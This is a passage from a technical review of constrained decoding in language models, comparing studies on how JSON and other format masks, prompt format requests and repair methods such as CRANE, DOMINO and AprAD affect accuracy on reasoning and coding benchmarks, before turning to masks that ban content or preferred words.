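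That second loss is weak evidence against masks, because two other OpenAI settings that return JSON without the schema mask did about as badly with three examples, at 69.5% and 62.6%. Something about JSON, or about the examples written in JSON, seems to have hurt the model on this task. Castillo advises developers to test both formats on their own task, since the mask matters to them only in combination with the format and the examples.

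### Base models and instruction-tuned models

*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) extended the comparison to eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other six had also been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). The main test was SQuAD, in which the model reads a passage and gives the phrase that answers a question. The mask required a JSON object with a single answer field, and Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each model and condition.

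All six instruction-tuned models lost accuracy with JSON, by between 2.4 and 11.3 points. Among the five base models, Llama-3-8B gained 17.1 points and Mistral-7B gained 6.8, but the other three lost between 17.3 and 34.0, more than any instruction-tuned model did. The average loss was 10.0 points for the base models and 8.3 for the tuned ones, so these results only weakly support Schall and de Melo's conclusion that base models often benefit from constraints. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, only two of the five base models improved on the strict score for individual instructions. All six tuned models got worse on that score, but some IFEval instructions concern punctuation or layout, and the JSON wrapper alone may violate them.

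The scoring on SQuAD also favours free text. Schall and de Melo counted an output as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in it. A free-text answer of up to 64 tokens can mention several candidate phrases, while a JSON field usually holds one. In a test of factual accuracy in short biographies, where extra claims can lower the score, five of the six tuned models scored higher with the mask. They also wrote less with it; Llama-3-8B, for example, stated about 45 facts per biography with the mask and 103 without it.

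One follow-up test isolates the mask's effect better than the main comparison does. Schall and de Melo kept the ordinary SQuAD prompt, which did not ask for JSON, and applied the mask. Every model scored lower than it had with the ordinary prompt and no mask. Four of the five base models lost between 57 and 71 points. Among the tuned models, OLMo-7B lost 42 points and the others lost between 3 and 15.

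When the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, a model rarely begins its answer with a brace, so the mask excluded nearly every correct output the model would have written. Most of the tuned models still performed fairly well when the prompt didn't mention the format, probably because their training had included a lot of JSON, but most of the base models did not perform well.

Schall and de Melo also tried adding a field for an explanation before the answer field. Scores fell by 2 to 39 points across all eleven models. They suggest that reasoning and following a structure at the same time may be too much for models of this size. But if the 64-token limit still applied, the explanation may have used up the space for the answer. Finding a phrase in a passage also requires little reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that require more, such as mathematics.

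### Separating the request from the mask

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues ran the comparison that earlier studies lacked. Each model answered the same questions in ordinary text, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then with the same prompt and a mask. The difference between the first two conditions measures how much the request lowers performance, and the difference between the last two measures how much the mask lowers it further.

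Lee and colleagues used JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the output formats. The reasoning tests were MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles about who owns what). The six open-weight models had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers sampled one answer per question at a temperature of 1 and did not cut off unlikely tokens, so the limit on losses under sampling applies to the mask comparison. They left out a condition with a mask and no format request because it produced incoherent text.

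Lee and colleagues measured average losses of 3.9 points from the request and 1.6 from the mask. They also checked 72 combinations of model, task and format for a statistically significant effect and found one in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the request alone, though the mask also contributed in 12 of the 36. In the other 3, the effect appeared only with the mask. These counts don't measure the size of the two effects, and a small effect is easy to miss on a test like GPQA, which has 198 questions.

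Lee and colleagues tried describing the format more fully in the prompt, with the full grammar, two worked examples or both, but most of the loss remained. Writing quality also fell. When they prompted Qwen3-8B to write in LaTeX, with no mask applied, its writing score from a judging model dropped by 13.7 points from 51.5. The loss was still 10.1 points after they stripped out the LaTeX commands, so most of it came from the writing itself.

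The request for a format may reduce accuracy by changing how much a model writes. Formatted outputs were shorter than free-text ones in 71% of cases, with a median difference of 162 tokens. About a quarter of the questions that a model had answered correctly in free text were answered incorrectly in the required format. That share was over 40% where the length had changed most, in either direction. This is consistent with the model leaving out working it needs, but doesn't prove it. At a temperature of 1, some answers would change on any second run, and hard questions are likely to vary more in both length and outcome.

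The three newer API models in the study, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost little or nothing when asked for a format, and on average scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than in free text. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Part of the newer models' gain came from ZebraLogic, where the required reasoning field seems to have led GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast to work through the clues more reliably. The developers have not published how they trained these models, so the newer models' better results could come from practice with structured output or from something more general.

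### Where the mask itself did harm

Lee and colleagues summarise their results by saying that models pay the tax at the prompt and not at the decoder. Their figures for MATH-500 are less tidy. This table gives the change from free text, in points, averaged over the three versions of the prompt:

| Model | JSON, request only | JSON with mask | XML, request only | XML with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
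| Qwen3-32B | −6.8 | −12.7 | −6.5 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9.1 | −15.6 | −4.6 | −9.3 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | −4.7 | −3.9 | −4.1 | −12.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | −6.3 | −9.8 | −5.7 | −13.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −11.9 | −22.8 | −6.0 | −13.4 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | −1.0 | −0.9 | −14.2 | −2.7 |

The mask nearly doubled the JSON loss for Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3-3B, and it made the XML loss worse for every model except Nemotron3-Nano. Averaged over all six models and all four formats, the request lowered MATH-500 scores by 6.1 points and the mask lowered them by a further 2.1. The average loss from the mask is much smaller because of Nemotron3-Nano, which did badly with unmasked XML and LaTeX and largely recovered with the mask. The other five models lost an average of 5.3 points from the request and a further 4.1 from the mask. Excluding a model after seeing its results is questionable, but it shows that an average loss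 of 1.6 points can hide a sizeable loss on mathematics.

The scoring may explain the loss. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in any format, and without the mask only 55.7% of outputs were in the format that the prompt had requested. A model could ignore that format, work through the problem in ordinary prose and still get credit. With the mask on, 92.2% of outputs were valid, so the model could rarely do this. The limit on losses under sampling allows a large loss here, because the prohibited outputs include every correct answer in the wrong format. There were probably many of these, since 44% of outputs were malformed without the mask.

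The largest loss in the study also came from a mask. GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in free text and about 86% when the prompt asked for XML. With an XML mask it scored 29.5%, 59.4 points below free text. The model had stopped doing the calculation. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask, and GPT-5.4-nano showed no such drop with a JSON mask. Lee and colleagues think GPT-5.4-nano's training in structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

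A model that handles a format well when asked to use it can still fail when a mask enforces it. The failure depends on the particular model and grammar, so a developer could not predict it from an average over many models.

Scoring can also exaggerate how much a format reduces performance. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.1 points when they used software to extract the answers, but 6.6 when they used a judge model that checked whether two answers were mathematically equivalent. The software had missed correct answers more often in structured output than in free text. In Markdown, the software rejected but the judge accepted 10.5% of all answers, compared with 3.3% in free text.

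### Reasoning before the format applies

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model finish its reasoning before it had to produce the format. In the first of two versions, the model answered in free text, with no mention of a format, and a second call rewrote the answer as JSON or one of the other formats. Qwen3-32B's average change on MATH-500 went from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 2. Compared with producing the format in a single call, the two-call method significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and made 2 worse. It uses roughly twice as many tokens.

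In the second method, the researchers turned on "thinking", which has the model write a long trace before its visible answer. The prompt included the format request from the start, but the mask applied only to the visible answer. This improved 43 combinations and made 11 worse, with an average gain of 9.2 points. That average overstates the recovery, because thinking also helps when no format is required. For example, Qwen3-32B rose from 84.4% to 93.7% on MATH-500 in free text. Compared with free text with thinking, which is a fairer baseline, formatted answers lost no more than about 3 points on average for any model and task, and often lost nothing.

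These results agree with the proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model needs room for its intermediate steps. They also show that the format request does little harm just by being in the prompt, since the thinking runs contained it too. Performance seems to depend on whether the model has already worked out the answer when it starts on the format. Thinking did not help with writing tasks, though. With a LaTeX prompt, Qwen3-32B's writing score fell by 6.8 points without thinking and by 8.4 with it, while rewriting in a second call cut the loss to 0.5. An essay has no short final answer to work out first, so the model still has to compose the text and the markup together.

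Other decoding methods use the same principle. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unrestricted draft first, and *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) starts applying the mask partway through a single output.

### Gains with matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues later argued that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and that it often helps. They used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve the tasks and one to extract answers. The tasks included GSM8K, Last Letter and a harder eight-name version of Last Letter. The solving models worked in three ways: they reasoned inside a JSON object, reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer, or reasoned freely and left the extracting model to write the answer.

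When Nguyen and colleagues combined a format constraint with a validity constraint, the masked score was at least as high as the unmasked one for every model, task and way of working. This is expected from their theorem when the mask covers only the answer, but it also follows from their strict scoring rule, which rejected any output that did not parse in the expected format. For example, a model that solved the problem in prose and added the JSON at the end got no credit in the JSON test.

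The results for GSM8K with reasoning inside JSON show the effect of this rule. Without a mask, 58.7% of Llama-3-8B's outputs parsed and 42.1% were correct, so about 72% of those that parsed were correct. With the mask, nearly all its outputs parsed and 71.8% were correct. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.9% with the mask, but about 91% of its unmasked outputs that parsed were already correct. The mask made far more answers usable, but the reasoning seems to have been about as good as before.

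The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues accepted malformed answers, so their unmasked models got credit for correct answers that the mask would have prevented. Nguyen and colleagues rejected malformed answers, so the mask removed none that would have earned credit. The first scoring method measures how well the model can reason, and the second measures how often other software gets a correct answer it can read.

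In an extreme case from *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), GPT-4o produced no valid JSON on GSM8K with one prompt because it wrapped the JSON in code-block markers, but a more forgiving parser recovered the right answer 95.7% of the time. In the same tests, small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with a mask as with a plain prompt. An optimised prompt gave better results at close to the original speed.

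Nguyen and colleagues also found that reasoning inside JSON can greatly reduce small models' accuracy, even with a mask. On Last Letter, with format and validity constraints in both cases, Llama-3-8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned first. SmolLM3-3B scored 0.2% and 63.4%, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% and 95.7%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt. They cannot rule out that the mask contributed, because Llama-3-8B's unmasked JSON outputs scored zero under strict parsing, and one cannot tell from that score whether the reasoning in them was sound.

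### Better extraction or knowledge of the answer

The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 points, for Llama-3-8B on Last Letter. The model reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer. It scored 53.6% both with no mask and with a mask that enforced only the JSON, and 71.0% when the mask also required an answer of exactly four letters. Across the ten models, the four-letter rule added between 1.0 and 17.4 points. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, had little room to improve and gained the least.

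Some of this is reformatting. One model wrote "H E N E", which any reader would have accepted, and the mask turned it into "hene". In other cases the mask corrected a mistake. A model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but joined them as "aaday". With only four letters allowed, it wrote "aady". Nguyen and colleagues give examples of both kinds but do not count them.

Their other results allow a rough estimate. When a larger model, Qwen3-32B, was given Llama-3-8B's free reasoning and wrote the answer as JSON, accuracy was 68.7% without a mask, and adding the format and four-letter rules raised it only to 71.3%. The larger model therefore recovered most of what the mask had gained. In Kurt's experiment with the same model, the mask similarly gained only about 2 points over lenient scoring of free text. Neither figure isolates the spacing problem, however. The larger model had the whole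 trace and could have corrected a badly joined answer.

The mask's rule also supplied a fact missing from the Last Letter prompts, which included instructions to join the letters but not that there should be four. Anyone can get this number by counting the names, so using it isn't cheating, but some of the improvement is due to the person who wrote the rule. The researchers could have separated the effect of supplying the number from the effect of enforcing it by adding a condition with the number in the prompt and no mask.

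Validity rules of this kind still prevent errors with little overhead when the set of possible answers is known. Their gains show that removing wrong answers is useful, but not that masking improves reasoning.

### Forcing the first words of the reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues tested a reasoning constraint by forcing the output to begin with "Let's think step by step", a phrase that earlier research had found to help. The comparison condition used the same format and validity rules without the forced opening.

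On GSM8K, the two smallest Qwen models gained 1.9 and 2.5 points, SmolLM3-3B gained 0.9, and the other four models changed by half a point or less. On AIME 2026, three models gained between 1.1 and 2.4 points and one, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the loss of 6.6 points is about two problems. Each score is an average of nine runs, and the runs varied by around 3 to 6 points, which is as much as most of these differences. The loss for Qwen3.5-4B may be real, but confirming it would take a larger test.

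Most of the prompts in these experiments already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the forced phrase added little to the instructions. It also restricted only the first few words and left the rest of the reasoning unconstrained, so even a clear null result would be weak evidence about rules that apply throughout the reasoning.

### From formats to prohibited content

A JSON mask acts on every output, often from the first token, which is why it can push a model so far from what it would have written. But a ban on instructions for making a weapon would almost never block a token while the model solves a school mathematics problem. Under sampling, a rule that the unmasked model breaks in one output in a thousand can change accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The losses in the format experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much such a ban would reduce performance on unrelated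 tasks.

The performance lost by requesting a format may not carry over to bans either. A model has to be told to write JSON, but a decoder can enforce a ban that the prompt never mentions. Lee and colleagues excluded masks without a matching prompt, and the SQuAD test that included them used a format that blocked almost everything the models would normally write. Neither study shows how a model performs when a rule missing from the prompt occasionally blocks a few phrases.

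The format experiments may underestimate how much capability a content rule removes on tasks close to the prohibited subject. JSON can hold any answer, but a content rule may exclude the correct answer or the only convenient way to explain it. Code generation is a closer comparison. *Language Models Need Some Space* found that masks which reject some valid programs can significantly impair a model's ability to write working code. The gains from validity constraints don't carry over to content rules either, because those constraints excluded only wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues made a first attempt to test the effect of content rules by forbidding a model's usual labels for film reviews.

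The most consistent finding in the format experiments is that models do better when they reason before the rule takes effect. This approach suits a ban on what the user sees, but not a ban on certain reasoning steps, because the mask must then apply during the reasoning.

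## Methods that try to undo the cost of masking

Researchers have attributed the accuracy lost under a mask to three causes: distorted sampling, awkward token boundaries and too little room for intermediate reasoning. Each explanation has led to a repair that also tests it. If removing a suspected cause restores the accuracy, that is evidence that the cause was real. The evidence is weaker when a repair also gives the model extra attempts or information, as several do.

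Giving the model room to reason and fixing faulty checkers have recovered the most performance on reasoning tasks. Correcting the distortion from masking has usually added less, though it helped more when the rule banned a letter of the alphabet. Such a ban is more like a content prohibition than a JSON format is.

### Learning which openings lead nowhere

Exact conditioning depends on each token's survival probability, its chance of leading to an allowed output. Park and colleagues use the term grammar-aligned decoding for the task of sampling from the exact distribution when the rule is a grammar. Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates the survival probabilities from its own earlier outputs:

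1. It starts by assuming that every legal opening has a survival probability of 1, so its first output is an ordinary masked one.
2. At each step of that output, it records how much probability the mask removed.
3. It works backwards from the last token to the first and lowers its estimate for each prefix along the way.
4. It generates another output with the new estimates and repeats the process.

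In Park and colleagues' binary-string example, an output that starts with 0 has to be 00000. After ASAp generates 00000 once, its estimate for starting with 0 drops from 1 to less than one in a billion, so it almost never starts with 0 again. They prove that the estimates are never too low and approach the true values as outputs accumulate.

That can take a very long time. The researchers gave Mistral-7B 15 small programming problems about text strings, 15 about strings of bits and six sentence-parsing tasks, and drew 2,000 outputs per problem with ASAp and another 2,000 with plain masking. The two methods solved nearly the same programming problems. On the bit problems, ASAp's outputs were correct 38% more often on average, but on the text problems they were correct 73% less often. On one problem, ASAp gave the right answer 1,588 times and masking gave it 12 times, while on another ASAp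 gave it 69 times and masking gave it 363 times.

In that last case, ASAp was still far from the exact distribution after 2,000 outputs, and plain masking happened to be closer on the researchers' main measure. But slow convergence may not explain all the lost answers. Across all the string problems, ASAp came closer than masking to the exact distribution on a second measure (a total squared error of 1.24 against 2.26) but still produced fewer correct programs.

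*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) attributes ASAp's remaining distortion to its use of a mask for every output. The paper's algorithm also adapts to earlier failures, but it uses rejection sampling, so the outputs it accepts are not distorted.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, avoid repeated sampling by training a small predictor in advance. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 outputs from the unmasked model and label each valid or invalid. The predictor learns to estimate a token's survival probability from the token itself and the checker's current position in the grammar. During generation, the decoder multiplies the masked probabilities by these estimates and rescales the results.

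A small neural network of this kind, tested with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for bit problems, came closer to the exact distribution than plain masking did on 11 of them. Its median divergence was about a seventh of masking's. ASAp, limited to 100 outputs per grammar, was further from the exact distribution than plain masking on 11 of the 14. An output took 3.0 seconds with plain masking, 3.6 with the neural network and 16.6 with ASAp. A simpler predictor took 2.5 seconds because it steered the model away from openings that forced long endings.

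The correction was less reliable on database queries, where the network improved on masking for three of the four queries tested. Özgü and colleagues measured speed and closeness to the exact distribution, but not whether the programs or queries were correct. Their results show that much of the distortion can be removed with little extra computation, but not how much the distortion had reduced accuracy.

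### Keeping several outputs at once

Sequential Monte Carlo is another way to approximate exact conditioning. The decoder writes several outputs in parallel, called particles, and repeats three operations. It extends each particle by a masked token, adjusts the particle's weight, and then resamples, which means that it drops some low-weight particles and copies high-weight ones in their place. With a mask as the only rule, the adjustment is

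$$w_t = w_{t-1} \times Z_t,$$

where Z is again the probability that the mask left in place at that step. A particle therefore loses weight whenever the mask pushes it through text the model considered unlikely.

In the earlier example of openings A and B, suppose nine particles open with A and one with B. The mask removes 99% of the probability along A and none along B, so each A particle gets a weight of 0.01 and the B particle gets a weight of 1. B now has 1/1.09, or about 92%, of the total weight, which is its share under exact conditioning. But if the model opens with B only 10% of the time, all ten particles will open with A in 35% of runs, and reweighting can't recover B.

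Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested the parts of this method separately. The table gives scores out of 100 for the reweighting alone, with ten particles and no resampling:

| Task | Model | No mask | Plain mask | Mask with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal in code | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
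| Proposing drug-like molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 18.9 | 22.8 |
| Writing database queries | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.1 | 55.9 | 59.7 |

Plain masking scored higher than no mask on all three tasks, so its distortion of the model's distribution did not cause a net loss of capability. Correcting the distortion raised scores by up to about 4 more points. On the planning task, the unmasked model was right only 6.3% of the time, and matching its distribution more closely didn't help.

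Loula and colleagues got larger improvements on most tasks by adding checks too slow to run on every possible token, such as simulating a plan or running a partly written program. These checks supply new information about whether an answer works. With these checks, reweighting still moved the outputs closer to the target distribution, but it improved accuracy only on database queries. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, on top of the computation needed to generate ten outputs. The researchers suggest that masking may distort code and other formal languages less than ordinary prose.

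### Outputs that never finish

A mask can allow every token in an output that never becomes valid. For example, a JSON checker may keep accepting opening braces because some longer text could still close them all. If the model reaches its token limit before closing them, the output is unusable.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, by Dang and colleagues, measured this failure on 1,000 requests that required Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to call a software function. Even with 16 particles, only 95.4% of the outputs from plain masking were valid JSON. The proposed fix works backwards from the token limit to find which positions in the grammar can still reach an ending in the remaining tokens, and blocks any token that leads elsewhere. With this fix, all outputs were valid, and generation was 10% slower than with no mask, compared with 8% slower for plain masking.

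Dang and colleagues also added a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model that they trained to imitate the language model. It is simple enough for the decoder to calculate survival probabilities under it exactly, and these then guide the choice of token. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Task | Particles | Plain mask | Mask that counts tokens | With hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
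| Function calls | 1 | 66.4 | not tabulated | 66.5 |
| Function calls | 16 | 69.7 | not tabulated | 71.6 |
| Database queries | 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Database queries | 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping more particles, which raised plain masking's score by 3.3 points on function calls and 7.4 on database queries. With a single particle, the guidance had no effect on function calls and made database queries worse. With eight particles, it was only 0.1 points better on queries than counting the remaining tokens. The 1.9-point gain on function calls could also come from finishing more outputs, since 4.6% of the outputs from plain masking were invalid.

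The guidance made each token take 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as with no mask, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. The smallest one reached 71.5% on function calls, almost the same as the largest. Building one took roughly two to five hours on a graphics processor. For a developer whose masked outputs sometimes run out of tokens, counting the tokens is clearly a better choice than the guidance.

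### Backing up after a banned letter

A required format usually leaves the model some way to express the same content, but a ban can block a word that the model has already half written. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking Mistral-7B for short texts that avoided one vowel. When the mask banned "i" from instructions for tying a tie, the model called the tie a "necktube" and gave its measurements in "unches". Some masked outputs replaced banned letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same.

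When the model writes something forbidden, the researchers' method, AprAD, lowers the probability of the text that led there, backs up by a random number of tokens, and generates new text from there. It tends to stop at a recent point where the model had several likely choices. Plain masking removes only the offending token, while the version of ASAp that Melcer and colleagues used returns to the beginning after every error.

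Four AI researchers rated 25 texts from each method without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Writing quality, 1 to 5 | Respect for the ban's intent, 1 to 3 | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Plain mask | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

In every condition, the prompt asked the model to avoid the letter, so the difference between the first two rows comes from the mask. The mask lowered writing quality by 1.12 points, and AprAD recovered 0.96 points. Each rater judged a different set of texts and the scores varied widely, so the size of the recovery is uncertain, but the misspellings leave little doubt about the cause. ASAp did badly because Melcer and colleagues stopped it after 2,000 model calls, when it had often written only a word or two.

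This is a loss of quality, whereas in the database tests the distortion only limited the gain. Nearly any English text contains the banned vowel, so the mask intervened constantly. A rule that rarely intervenes should do much less damage, and a second experiment in the paper supports this. Melcer and colleagues used a checker that detects undefined names in a program, and tested it on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks. The checker changed the output of Starcoder2-15B on about a fifth of the tasks. Across all tasks, the model's first attempt passed 30.6% of the time with no mask, 30.8% with a plain mask and 31.6% with either AprAD or ASAp.

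On the affected tasks, the pass rates were 21.4% with no mask, 22.1% with a plain mask, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. AprAD needed 8% more model calls on these tasks and ASAp 56% more. The plain mask barely helped, presumably because it blocked an undefined name only after the model had committed to code that needed it. Going back let the model write the code differently. The rule excluded only programming errors, so the gain does not show that banning useful content would also be harmless.

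### Awkward token boundaries

The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, and a model's training covers only some of them. A poorly designed mask can block the usual split even when the text is legal. Many models, for instance, have a single token for a space followed by a quotation mark, but a JSON grammar treats the two characters as separate symbols. A checker that considers only tokens that fit within one symbol rejects the combined token, so the model has to write the two characters separately or choose different spacing.

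Words can be affected too, because most English words have a token that includes the space in front of them. If a template has already supplied the space, the model must begin the word with a less familiar token or spell it in pieces. The text looks normal, but the model now continues from a token sequence it would rarely have produced.

Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, call a mask minimally invasive if it leaves the model able to produce every valid output that it could produce without the mask. Their software, DOMINO, works out in advance which tokens can span several grammar symbols at each position. To measure the effect, they asked for GSM8K answers in JSON, with five worked examples in the prompt, and varied how many extra symbols a token could run into. Accuracy in per cent was:

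| Mask | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 15.5 |
| No extra symbols | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| One extra symbol | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Any number of symbols | 41.8 | 15.7 |

The model, the prompt and the written grammar stay the same in all the masked rows, so this test isolates the checker's effect better than most of the others. The narrowest checker lowered Mistral-7B's score by 10.7 points, while the full one did not lower it. Llama-2-13B's score fell to zero with the narrowest checker and recovered completely with the full one. In the paper's main comparison, Llama-2-13B scored 26.2% unmasked, and DOMINO matched that too.

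A partial repair can be worse than no repair, since allowing one extra symbol hurt Mistral-7B more than allowing none. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that the missing tokens caused the models to use irregular spacing and prevented Llama-2-13B from writing a list with more than one object. If a model lays out its working as a list, a restriction like that removes steps of the calculation, so unfamiliar tokens may not be the only cause of the loss.

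Accuracy also fell with widely used software, though by less. Mistral-7B scored 37.5% with the grammar mask in llama.cpp, a program for running models, and 34.5% with a fixed template in the Guidance library. When the task was to pick out names of people, places and organisations, the Guidance template cut the model's accuracy from 21.0% to 9.8%. DOMINO again matched the unmasked score.

DOMINO did not sacrifice speed for accuracy on GSM8K. It generated answers 1.77 times as fast as the unmasked model, because it could predict the routine parts of the JSON and have the model check several tokens at once. On C programs, it ran at 0.78 times the unmasked speed with Mistral-7B. Preparing a grammar took one to five seconds in most cases and about 20 seconds for C.

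This loss is avoidable because it comes from the checker blocking outputs that the written rule allows. Researchers who tested JSON output with such a checker would wrongly attribute the loss to JSON.

### Giving the model room to reason

The CRANE theorem says that a grammar of short answers can leave a model unable to carry out long calculations. The CRANE algorithm restores the missing space by switching the mask on and off:

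1. The prompt and its worked examples teach the model to put mathematical expressions between two markers, << and >>.
2. The model writes its reasoning with no mask.
3. When it writes the opening marker, the decoder starts enforcing the grammar.
4. When it writes the closing marker, the mask switches off, and the model can carry on reasoning.

The markers can appear several times, so the mask also checks expressions in the middle of the working. Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Symbolic, the set of symbolic word problems from their short-answer tests. The mask required a well-formed expression that used only variables from the problem. All conditions used greedy decoding and eight worked examples:

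| Model | Masked short answer, % | Free reasoning, no mask, % | CRANE, % | Average tokens, masked short answer | Average tokens, CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 | 26 | 31 | 25 | 131 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35 | 37 | 39 | 25 | 155 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 | 27 | 159 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 30 | 33 | 36 | 170 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 | 24 | 29 | 17 | 236 |
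| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13 | 21 | 31 | 17 | 269 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 45 | 26 | 159 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30 | 32 | 38 | 30 | 245 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 43 | 46 | 34 | 238 |

CRANE scored 3 to 18 points higher than the masked short answers, with an average gain of 8.3. Free reasoning without a mask accounted for 3.2 points of that average gain, and CRANE added the other 5.1. Between 5% and 18% of the expressions that the models wrote after free reasoning had invalid syntax, and the mask prevented many of those errors. It also ruled out variables that the problem had not defined. The same kind of mask had accompanied low scores on short answers, but it improved accuracy when the model could work through the problem first.

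CRANE used about 5 to 16 times as many tokens as a masked short answer, nearly all of them for reasoning. It used at most 24 more tokens on average than free reasoning, so it adds little output for a model that would write out its working anyway.

A second test used FOLIO, in which models translate written arguments into formal logic. The grammar allowed free text in comments, so even the plain mask left room for reasoning. Three models wrote translations of 203 problems, and a theorem prover checked them:

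| Model | Free reasoning, no mask, % | Plain mask, % | CRANE, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7 | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 | 37.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 39.4 | 46.3 |

Plain masking now did better than no mask for all three models. CRANE still scored 3 to 7 points higher than plain masking, perhaps because the models reason better in ordinary text than in program comments. CRANE used slightly more tokens than plain masking for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fewer for the other two.

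In draft-conditioned decoding, a method from Reddy and colleagues, the model writes a draft without masking and then the masked output, which separates the two stages completely. The draft contains the model's working, and it should also reduce distortion, since the model is more likely to write text that it can copy or adapt from the draft. An improvement therefore can't be attributed to either effect alone. The main drawback is a second round of generation, much as in the two-call method from *The Format Tax*.

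Nguyen and colleagues' *Thinking Before Constraining* also constrains only part of the output, in one pass and without CRANE's special markers. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace or the end-of-text token. The decoder then enforces a JSON object with a single field for the final answer. Because the end-of-text token is a trigger, the model can't stop without giving its answer in JSON. The method adds only 10 to 20 tokens.

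They reused the prompts from Tam and colleagues, with no worked examples, and compared the results with that team's free-text scores, for which a second model had extracted the answers:

| Model | Task | Free text with a second model, % | Trigger-based mask, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Last Letter | 56.8 | 65.9 |
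| Llama-3-8B | Shuffled Objects | 27.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Shuffled Objects | 49.4 | 50.8 |

The only loss is one point, much less than the variation between prompt wordings. Neither method restricts the reasoning, so the gains probably come from reading the answer more accurately. In one example, Llama-3-8B correctly concluded that a dancer's partner was Helga but did not say which option that was, and the mask made it give the letter A.

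The same Llama model had scored 65.4% on GSM8K and 7.6% on Last Letter in JSON mode, which gives a rough comparison with masking from the start. The faulty prompts in that test probably explain part of the gap. Still, the increase from 7.6% to 69.1% on Last Letter is far larger than the average gains from correcting the sampling distribution, and it required a few extra tokens beyond the reasoning itself.

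## Experiments that block a model's preferred words

A prohibition usually removes particular words, and the model must continue with others. Researchers have tested bans as severe as blocking the most likely token at nearly every word and as mild as blocking a list of overused phrases. The loss of capability ranges from almost total to too small to measure, depending mainly on how often the ban changes the model's choice of word and whether other words can serve the same purpose.

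### Blocking the first choice at every word

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, ran the most severe of these tests. Their decoder works as follows:

1. It looks at the model's most likely next token.
2. If that token would start a new word, the decoder masks the top 1, 2, 4 or 8 tokens, depending on the setting.
3. It then takes the most likely token that remains, which is the model's second choice if it masked one token and its ninth choice if it masked eight.
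4. It lets the model finish the word without interference and repeats the process at the next word.

The prompt stays the same and doesn't mention the rule. The decoder detects the start of a word by a marker on some tokens, which usually represents a leading space. It can miss numerals and words attached to punctuation, so the mask probably doesn't cover some of the numbers in a calculation.

The rule blocks a token based only on its rank, not on a list of banned words, so the decoder may block a word at one position and allow it at the next.

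To measure how far the mask pushes the model from its first choice, Kamijo and colleagues use *injected surprisal*:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{most likely token})}{P(\text{token written instead})}$$

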